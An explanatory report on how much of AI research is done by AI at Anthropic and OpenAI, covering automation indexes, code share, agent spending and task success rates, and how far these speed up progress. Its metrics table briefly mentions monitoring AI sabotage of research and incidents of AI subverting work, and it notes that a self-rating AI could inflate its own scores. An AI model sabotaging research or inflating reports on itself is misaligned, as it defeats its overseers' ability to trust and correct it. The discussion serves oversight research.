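# How Much AI Research Is Done by AI, and Whether That Speeds Up AI Progress

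## Research inputs, research outputs and the pace of AI progress

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It covers inventing new ways to train models, writing the software that trains them, gathering data and running experiments. Most work on frontier models, the most capable of their day, happens at a few companies, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

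Those companies now give a growing part of the work to their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, when they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots. In 2025 they began using coding agents (models that can take many steps on their own) to write and edit whole files. By 2026 the agents were also running code and passing hours of work to other agents.

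People have speculated about machines that improve machines since at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about the modern version of this idea, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. According to the report, some observers see today's use of AI for research as the early stages of the process Good described, while others see AI as a better tool, comparable to modern programming languages or the spreadsheet.

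Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, put the company's progress at roughly twice its earlier rate. These figures alone don't show that Claude's share of the work caused the faster progress, because several steps lie between the work going into research and the speed of its results, and gains can be lost at each step.

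### How a company makes a frontier model

AI research starts with a hypothesis that some change to a model's design, data or training will make it better. Researchers test the hypothesis on small models because full-sized training runs are too expensive for testing guesses. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how they spent their time, and they described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Thinking up the hypothesis was vital but fairly quick. Coding and debugging took much longer, and stayed central even for people who had moved into planning and management. One researcher had spent at least a month programming variants of sparse attention, a technique in which a model relates each word to only some of the other words in a text. The sample is small and the interviews predate today's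 agents, but they give a useful picture of how researchers divided their time when humans still did nearly all of the work.

Ideas that pass the small tests go into pretraining, in which the company trains a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Someone has to build the practice environments for those tasks, and an employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than one person could have made. Staff also evaluate the model's ability and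 safety during and after training, and use what they find to develop the next round of ideas.

Research scientists and research engineers do most of this work. According to Toner and colleagues, scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and build datasets and environments. In practice the roles overlap.

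AI has advanced much further on engineering tasks than on scientific ones. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends largely on whether the tasks it does well are the ones that were holding research back.

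### Inputs and outputs

The inputs to AI research are human labour, AI labour, experiment compute and data. AI labour is the work that agents do. Experiment compute is the computing power that a company uses to test ideas, as distinct from what it uses to train the final model. Data includes the text for pretraining and the tasks for reinforcement learning.

What comes out is better methods and, through them, more capable models. Researchers often express a better method as a compute multiplier: if a new training recipe reaches the same capability with half the computing power, it is a multiplier of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to define overall capability, or effective compute, as a product:

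effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A company that triples its training compute while its methods become twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Research contributed only the twofold efficiency gain. The company tripled its compute by buying or renting chips, which would have raised capability even without new research. Faster improvement in models is therefore not proof that research has sped up, let alone that AI has sped it up.

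Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The first and third describe research inputs and the second describes supervision, so none of them measures how fast the models are improving.

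The main output of AI research, a better model, is also an input to further research. Researchers often start using a new model for their own work before the company releases it, so a better model soon means better AI labour. People who expect an intelligence explosion are interested in this feedback loop. Whether it speeds up or dies away depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

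### From automated tasks to measured capability

The trip has four stages:

automated tasks → researcher productivity → research progress → measured capability

Task automation is usually measured as an automation share, the fraction of AI R&D work that AI does at or above a stated level of independence. The share depends heavily on the level chosen. Anthropic's figure is 26%, but it would be more than 90% if it included work in which Claude collaborates under close direction, and zero if it included only work with no human involved.

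**Researcher productivity.** Uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it, measured by the value of the work rather than its volume or speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of the gain in the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the example of a tool that draws a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

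Serial labour acceleration is a stricter version of uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains it with a hypothetical trade. Suppose a company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking, without tiring. AI is then giving the company a serial labour acceleration of four. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She notes that hiring ten times as many people would not achieve this, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

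**Research progress** is the rate at which better methods are developed. It depends on labour and on how many experiments the company has the chips to run.

**Measured capability** reflects both research progress and growth in training compute, and is usually based on scores on sets of test tasks. The progress multiplier applies at this end of the chain. It is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than under a stated baseline.

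Kwa used one published figure to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of about 2.8. Putting that into a formula in which computing power counts for nearly as much as labour gives research that runs about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is a little lower, about 2.5, and colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions, so the exact values deserve little weight. The more robust finding is that research speeds up by less than code output, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and labour is only part of what research needs.

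A bakery example shows how the shrinkage can be total. Suppose a baker has one oven, each batch bakes for 40 minutes, and kneading the next batch by hand takes 30. The shop produces a batch every 40 minutes. If the baker buys a machine that kneads in three minutes, kneading is fully automated and ten times as fast, but the shop still produces a batch every 40 minutes because the oven is the limit. With a second oven, the machine does raise output, because the shop can then produce a batch every 20 minutes, compared with every 30 if the baker kneads by hand.

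Experiment compute is the closest equivalent to the oven in AI research, though people can be a bottleneck too. At Anthropic, human review of code became a new constraint once agents were producing far more of it. The oven comparison also understates how much extra labour can help. An oven bakes everything at the same speed, but researchers with more time can plan their experiments better and waste fewer of them, which can partly make up for scarce chips. How much extra labour can compensate is one of the main points in dispute.

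### Twice as fast as what?

A progress multiplier means nothing until its baseline is named, and two baselines are in common use.

The no-AI counterfactual is how fast the same company would be improving its models today with the same staff, chips and research problems but no AI assistance. The historical rate is how fast the company actually improved its models in some earlier period. "Twice as fast as it would be without AI" and "twice as fast as last year" are different claims, though people often treat them as the same. The invented cases below show how much the two speedups can differ. Pace is in points per year on some capability scale, and the company had no AI assistance a year ago.

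| Case | Pace a year ago | Pace now | Pace now without AI | Compared with last year | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research has become harder and AI makes up the loss | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1× | 2× |
| The company bought many more chips and AI helps a little | 10 | 20 | 18 | 2× | 1.1× |
| AI helps a lot and nothing else has changed | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2× | 2× |

The top row is the easiest to misread. Easy improvements tend to get used up, so each further gain takes more effort than the last. A company in that position could truthfully report that AI had doubled its speed, even though its models were improving no faster than before.

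In reality last year's researchers had AI too, which pulls the two comparisons further apart. The relation between them is simple arithmetic:

pace now ÷ pace then = (AI's multiplier now ÷ AI's multiplier then) × (no-AI pace now ÷ no-AI pace then)

If AI made the company 1.6 times as fast last year and makes it twice as fast now, the growth in AI's help alone would raise the company's pace by a factor of 1.25. If the pace without AI has meanwhile dropped by a fifth, the two changes cancel and the overall pace stays the same. AI speeds up progress from one year to the next only when its contribution grows, even if that contribution is already large.

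The published evidence uses both baselines. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have "without access to any AI models". This is a no-AI comparison, and it concerns uplift, which is two stages short of measured capability. METR's doubling is relative to a historical period, March 2024 to October 2025, according to the conclusions that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's safety policy combines the two baselines. According to Cotra, its threshold requires both that progress be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and that AI be a plausible cause of the difference.

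The historical rate of progress is easier to measure than the counterfactual rate without AI, because a company can look up its old test scores, although the result can depend on the reference period chosen. No company can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI, so every figure for that rate is an estimate, either from a model or from the people doing the work.

### Why the pace matters

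NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying, in response to METR's report, that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". It takes time to find, understand and fix a dangerous flaw in a model, and to write a law. If capabilities arrive twice as fast, researchers and governments have half as long to prepare for each step.

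Automating AI research could weaken oversight even if it doesn't speed up progress. Toner and colleagues expect people to understand and control less of the research process as AI does more of it. The table of proposed metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) has separate columns for the extent of automation, AI progress and oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the metrics from Anthropic or OpenAI addresses how well staff understand the work. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks for no clear reason, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

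## Rating research tasks by how much AI does

The most direct way to measure how much AI research AI does is to list the tasks involved and rate AI's part in each one. Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from this kind of rating. The research group Epoch AI introduced the rating scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* in June 2026, three months before Anthropic released its figure.

The list is meant to improve forecasts of when AI will be able to do all of AI research. Forecasters usually extend some other trend, such as growth in effective compute or in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Those trends are easy to measure but cover only part of the job. A model that can further train a small, old language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. With a full list of tasks, a forecaster could see which parts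 of the job a rising test score covers.

### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation already have a list like this for the whole US economy, the O\*NET database, which describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. They have used it to estimate, for example, how many American workers' jobs language models might affect. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", an occupation with 15 tasks. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. A single rating for that task would be of little use to a forecaster, because AI might be excellent at fixing bugs but poor at deciding which training method deserves a bigger test, and the task includes both.

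Epoch AI's three authors therefore wrote a narrower list, drawing on earlier research and their own brainstorming. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers everything from carrying out training runs to serving models to the public. It has three subcategories:

- monitoring runs, which means watching them in progress, catching problems and getting a troubled run back on course
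- operating the hardware, which means keeping large clusters of chips healthy and busy
- keeping the models that the public uses stable and fast

Each subcategory contains individual tasks. The authors split a task in two whenever they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times. They were especially thorough with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how good AI is at these. They considered organising the list by stage of model development, but tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared at every stage.

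The authors rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. The right-hand column below illustrates the scale with invented examples for one task, watching a training run.

| Level | What AI does | Example: watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts and fixes faults by hand |
| 1: Marginal | Helps now and then, without changing how the work happens or who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
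| 2: Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the model's errors, and the engineer checks the script and interprets the plot |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer points out a fault, an agent searches the logs and drafts a fix, and the engineer decides what to do next |
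| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy overnight, and the agent finds a fault, works out the cause and prepares a restart for approval |
| 5: Autonomous | Completes the task with little or no human involvement | The agent finds the fault, fixes it and restarts the run while the engineers work on something else |

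These levels describe how people and AI divide a task, not how well or how fast it gets done. A company could move a task from level 3 to level 4 and accept worse results because its staff valued the time they saved more than the quality they lost.

The authors call their ratings "quite subjective", and the newsletter that published the list has a standing notice that its posts don't necessarily reflect the views of Epoch AI as a whole. They suggest that internal benchmarks could improve on their judgement, and that researchers could sort a company's internal logs of AI use by task, though only the companies have the data for that.

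### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, based on its own data. The company adopted Epoch AI's scale and labelled the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

The calculation starts from records of the company's work. According to Mint, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal documentation. The next step is to rate the work on the scale, which AI can help with. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists "the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work" among the difficulties Anthropic acknowledges. The last step is to add up the work at each level and express it as a share of all the AI R&D work measured.

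In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5, which leaves less than 10% at AL2 or below. The 90% includes the 26% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so at least 64% of the work was at exactly AL3, with a person directing Claude closely.

The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic defines Claude as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a broad instruction while people supervise. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude did that share of the research alone, or that it was in charge of a quarter of the company's projects. Other evidence from inside the company fits this. In findings that Mowshowitz quotes, METR reported hearing that AI was speeding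 up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, rather than by working autonomously.

No work is at AL5, partly because the definition is demanding. Epoch AI's level 5 requires AI to complete one task with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, also requires the AI to identify the problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution, with no human involvement at all. An agent that tidied up a dataset every night without supervision could be at level 5 under Epoch AI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

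### How the weighting changes the result

Turning ratings into a percentage means deciding how much each task counts. Mint and Business Today describe the index's records and scale but not its weights, which can change the percentage a great deal. In the invented example below, a research team has five tasks, and the last three columns each apply different weights to the same ratings.

| Task | Level | Equal weights | Weighted by human hours | Weighted by importance to progress |
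|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 4 | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Watching training runs | 4 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Analysing results | 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Keeping the chips running | 3 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Choosing which experiments to run | 2 | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| **Share at level 4 or above** | | **40%** | **60%** | **25%** |
| **Share at level 3 or above** | | **80%** | **95%** | **60%** |

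So AI leads 25%, 40% or 60% of this team's work, depending on the weights. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and each way of weighting has its own problem.

With equal weights, the result depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If the team split "choosing which experiments to run" into four tasks, all at level 2, the list would have eight tasks and the share at level 4 would drop from 40% to 25%, even though nobody's work had changed. Epoch AI divided its list more finely for tasks that need taste, so a simple average would give those tasks extra weight.

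Weighting by human hours seems more natural, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, which would supply the data. But automation changes the hours. Suppose the team spent 100 hours a week on the five tasks before Claude cut coding from 45 hours to 5 and watching runs from 15 hours to 5. The team now spends 50 hours, of which only 10 go to the two tasks that Claude leads. Weighted by current hours, AI's share has fallen from 60% to 20% because automation saved time on those tasks. A company can avoid this by fixing the weights at their level before automation, but those become outdated as the job changes. It could also use the hours that the work would take by hand, but that counts a lot of work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

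People want to know how much AI contributes to better models, and weighting tasks by importance comes closest to answering that question. Importance is also the hardest weight to measure, because nobody can tell how much of a new model's ability came from choosing the right experiments and how much from coding them well. Researchers can give their opinions, but they may disagree widely.

An index that draws on written records can accidentally introduce another weighting, because work that generates many messages may count for more than work a researcher does alone with a notebook. AI agents write messages too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe agents that "flit through Slack chats" at the company. If the amount of text affected the weights, agents that wrote more messages could raise the AI share without doing any more research.

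Weighting tasks by importance would probably give a figure lower than 26%, because Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out experiments. At the end of November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported that people across AI companies still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Those decisions take few hours and leave few records, but they affect the value of all the work that follows. However, if good ideas were plentiful and the main obstacle were the labour of testing them, the tasks that Claude leads would be the important ones.

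### How reliable the ratings are

Claude could be too generous if it rates records of its own work. Even a modest error would matter, because so much of the work is just below AL4. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the rater's only mistake is to promote one in ten pieces of AL3 work to AL4. If the rater reported that 26% of the work was at AL4 or above, the true share would be about 19%.

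The February figure is some evidence that the rater did not give AL4 too freely, since AL4's share was below 1% that month. If half the work was already at AL3 in February, the rater could have wrongly promoted at most one in fifty of those pieces to AL4. The comparison only works if the same rater, with the same instructions, assessed both months. If Anthropic used a newer version of Claude for the later records, some of the rise could come from the change of rater.

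Missing evidence is a problem for human raters as well as for Claude. A researcher who corrects an agent in conversation with a colleague, or who rewrites its code, may leave no trace on Slack, so the agent's work would look more independent than it was. The opposite error is also possible, since nobody may have a reason to mention a job that an agent completes without trouble. Independent raters could check a random sample of the records without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic's plans would allow something like this, since it intends to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measurements such as the index.

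Each level covers a wide range. AL4 includes both an agent whose work a person approves at a glance and one that needs correcting every hour, as long as the agent completes most of the task. An agent can therefore improve a lot within a level without changing the index, while a small improvement that moves an agent up a level can change the index a lot.

Suppose AI does 45% of the work in each of ten equally important tasks. If "most of the task" means more than half, AI leads none of them. If a new model raises AI's share of each task to 55%, AI leads all ten, and the index goes from 0% to 100% even though AI's contribution has risen by only ten percentage points. Real tasks vary more than this, but the index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a much steadier improvement in what Claude can do. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, so the index could make another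 large jump without an equally large improvement in the model.

Ratings depend on what counts as one task. A researcher might direct a project through twenty narrow requests, each of which Claude completes from a short prompt. A rater could count this as one AL3 project under close direction or as twenty AL4 tasks. The AL4 share could therefore rise because staff had learned to divide their projects differently. Epoch AI's list would help if raters used its tasks as fixed units, but more than sixty tasks still leave plenty of room for interpretation.

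**Lists that miss new kinds of work.** Automation creates new tasks for people as well as removing old ones. Wilmers and colleagues found that even for Anthropic's non-technical employees, reading everything their Claude agents produced would take half the working week. Staff have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. A task list from 2024 would have had no good place for this work, so an index based on it would leave out some of what people now do and overstate the share of work AI has taken over.

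A fixed list of human tasks can also understate AI's role, because it leaves out useful things that agents may do but no human researcher ever did. Other tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they have other ways of sharing information. Epoch AI also accepts that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, in which case a list based on human workflows would miss the most important developments. It invites corrections and expects the list to need regular revision. Revisions would make the list more accurate but make ratings harder to compare from year to year.

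Comparing companies is harder still. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard methodology exists, according to Business Today, although it says other AI companies could publish similar measurements. If a competitor reported 40% next year, the difference could come from its records, its weighting or its raters. Changes within one company over time are more informative, provided it keeps the same method.

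Despite these problems, the index is useful evidence. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter is too large for rating noise alone to explain, and it matches the shift towards agents that Anthropic's staff describe. The direction of change is much more reliable than the exact value of 26%. The index also doesn't show how much faster the company's researchers work, which depends on how much time AI saves them on each task and what they do with that time.

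### Extrapolating the index

Epoch AI's researchers hoped that an improved version of their ratings would give forecasters a trend to extend. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has already extended a trend in Anthropic's data. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd concludes that, if the trend continued, Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and the work could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. He adds that other methods give similar dates.

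Any such forecast depends on the assumed shape of the growth curve. Campbell reports that Anthropic's published chart goes back to August 2025, but the AL4 share was still below 1% in February, so nearly all the growth came in the following six months. The table below extends that growth in three ways, taking the share as 1% in February and 26% in August. These calculations are illustrative and are not Todd's.

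| Assumption about the AL4 share | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps rising by the same number of points each month | February 2027 | Late November 2027 |
| It follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slowing as it nears 100% | October 2026 | Late January 2027 |
| It keeps multiplying at the same rate until it hits 100% | September 2026 | October 2026 |

The last row is almost certainly wrong already. In that projection, Claude leads essentially all research tasks by the end of October 2026, including choosing research priorities, but the UK AI Security Institute found that people were still choosing them a month later. The other two rows remain possible, and they reach 90% ten months apart. The S-shaped curve is also sensitive to its starting point, reaching 90% about a month earlier if the February share was 0.5% instead of 1%.

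Todd's first date doesn't require growth as fast as the S-shaped curve, since a straight line would put more than two-thirds of the work at AL4 by mid-2027. The forecast assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as those Claude has already taken over. They may not be, because companies tend to automate the easiest work first, and what remains probably includes more of the judgement about goals that Claude is worst at. But if many tasks are just below the AL4 boundary, the share at AL4 could keep rising quickly for a while even if the last few tasks are hard to automate.

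The second date rests on much weaker evidence. If "full automation" means AL5, there is no trend to extend, because the index has never recorded any work at that level. Todd has to assume that tasks will move from AL4 to AL5 about as quickly as they moved from AL3 to AL4. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reads the chart in a similar way. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI's part in the research is "becoming closer and closer to fully autonomous". But unlike the earlier moves, reaching AL5 means removing people who supervise and approve the work. A company might keep those people even when its models could do the work without them, so that it knew what the models were doing.

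Agreement with other forecasts adds some support, but less than if the methods were independent. Many of them also assume that recent trends in AI will continue, so a single obstacle could make them all wrong. Company policy could also break the trend. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements to shift if AI developers coordinated on the pace of frontier development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged them to do.

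## Code, spending, agent use and research tests as gauges of automation

Anthropic's index depends on judgements about who did each piece of work. AI companies also have records that require less judgement, such as the code their staff merge, the cost of running agents and scores on research tests. These are easier to collect, but they can all change for reasons that have little to do with automation.

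*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which came out in March 2026, proposes fourteen metrics in four categories:

| Category | What a company would record |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI under orders to sabotage research; AI's tendency to misbehave in tests; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
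| Surveys | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in work that AI produced; incidents in which AI subverted real research |
| Organisation | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; the capital share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

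Several of these concern oversight or the pace of progress. To track how much research AI does, the paper recommends starting with headcount, the division of computing power and the capital share, because companies can mostly work them out from existing records. Headcount alone is hard to interpret. A company that automates most of its research might hire more people, because each person's decisions would then direct far more work.

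### Spending, computing power and time

The capital share is the part of research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

If agents take over work from people, the share of spending that goes to chips rather than salaries should rise. But bigger training runs also raise that share. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests combining it with a breakdown of computing power by use: training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference. Internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff, including coding agents, is the part that should grow with automation.

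The invented company below shows why the two metrics work better together. Costs are in millions of dollars and leave out computing power for customers.

| Case | Training and experiments | Agents | Staff | Capital share | Agents' share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 550 | 50 | 400 | 60% | 8% |
| A much bigger training run | 1,550 | 50 | 400 | 80% | 3% |
| Chip prices double | 1,100 | 100 | 400 | 75% | 8% |
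| Agents replace half the staff | 550 | 250 | 200 | 80% | 31% |
| Agents do more and all the staff stay | 550 | 250 | 400 | 67% | 31% |

The bigger training run and the loss of half the staff both produce a capital share of 80%, although only the staff loss involves automation. When agents take on much more work and nobody leaves, the capital share rises only from 60% to 67%. Agents' share of computing power detects both cases of automation, but it would fall if agents needed less computing power to do the same work.

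Outsiders can rarely calculate either number. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pretraining. The paper suggests that governments could collect these figures confidentially.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the median use of coding agents by the company's researchers at more than $600 a day in mid-August. The report's November update put it at $2,400 by October. Both figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the company's own costs are probably lower. Spending quadrupled in about two months, but it is very unlikely that the amount of useful research by agents did too, because bills also rise when staff switch to a more expensive model or leave agents running on jobs that fail.

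The median also doesn't reflect most of the spending. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October, nearly ten times the median. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the figure was $11,000 in September. A small group of heavy users could therefore double total spending while most people's work changed little.

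**Researchers' time** is harder to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes software that uses AI to sort whatever is on a researcher's screen into categories. Some categories cover the research itself, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers. Others cover managing AI agents, such as giving them instructions, reviewing what they produce and fixing their mistakes. A large shift in time from the research itself to managing agents would be strong evidence of automation.

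The same shift could also mean that the agents were bad. A researcher might spend 60% of the week directing ten agents that do excellent work, or repairing the output of a single agent. Records of defects in AI-produced work would help distinguish these cases. The software would also not record any thinking that people do away from their screens, where they may make their most important decisions.

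OpenAI's November report includes a rougher measure of researchers' time, by research area instead of activity. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September because of new hires and existing researchers moving into the area. Such staffing changes alter how researchers spend their time even when AI's abilities stay the same, which is another reason to be careful with time records.

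### Code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts don't measure quality.

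*Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a comparable share for Google of 50% of new code, from its parent company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. That figure is several months older than Anthropic's and covers the whole company, where most code is unrelated to AI research. The difference between 50% and 80% is therefore poor evidence about which company has automated more of its AI R&D.

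Anthropic's two figures imply that most of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to write rather than replacing it. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. Even if Claude wrote all 800, only 100 could replace lines the engineer used to write. If Claude wrote exactly 80%, the engineer would still write 160 lines a day, more than in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months. Perhaps some of Claude's code is recorded as written by people, or perhaps company-wide averages don't describe the typical engineer.

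Extra code can be very valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so it probably wouldn't have been done without Claude. But an agent can write 300 lines where a careful engineer would write 50, which raises both the amount of code and the share written by AI. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.

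Each active contributor at OpenAI also ships several times as much code as before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. OpenAI describes such numbers as easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely code volume tracks research progress.

### Agents at work

OpenAI measures its agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight hours. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. By October, it used 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the May level, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is about 46 hours of running time a day for each researcher, or roughly two agents running around the clock.

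The August figure of 3.1 is per working day, while the October figure of 5.7 is per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure is about eight per working day, so agent use grew faster after August than the raw figures suggest.

Running time measures effort, so six hours an agent spends pursuing a mistake add as much to the total as six hours spent fixing it. A faster agent would lower the total while doing the same work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

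Counts of agents are also hard to interpret. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at some point in the day, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. OpenAI includes subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle parts of a job. A researcher who makes a single request can therefore appear to be running five agents, and a change in how the software divides up jobs could suddenly raise the count.

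OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period and would have allowed more experiments anyway.

Perhaps the most persuasive sign of automation at OpenAI is that researchers ask for technical help less often. They post fewer requests on one of the main internal support channels. Attendance has fallen at the troubleshooting office hours that several teams held, and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence is partly anecdotal and covers only one kind of work, but unlike lines of code and running time, it isn't inflated when agents simply produce more text. Agents reduce requests for help only if people find their answers good enough.

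### How often agents finish real tasks

Success rates on real work are a better gauge than activity. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task that researchers give to agents, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

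Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. The success rate was only 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building environments for training and evaluation, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose, for example, that researchers give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring runs and writing code for running models, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report did find notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work where agents do best. Changes in delegation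 can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems.

Counting only unaided successes leaves out a lot of useful work. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Those tasks may still have taken much less time than a person would have needed alone.

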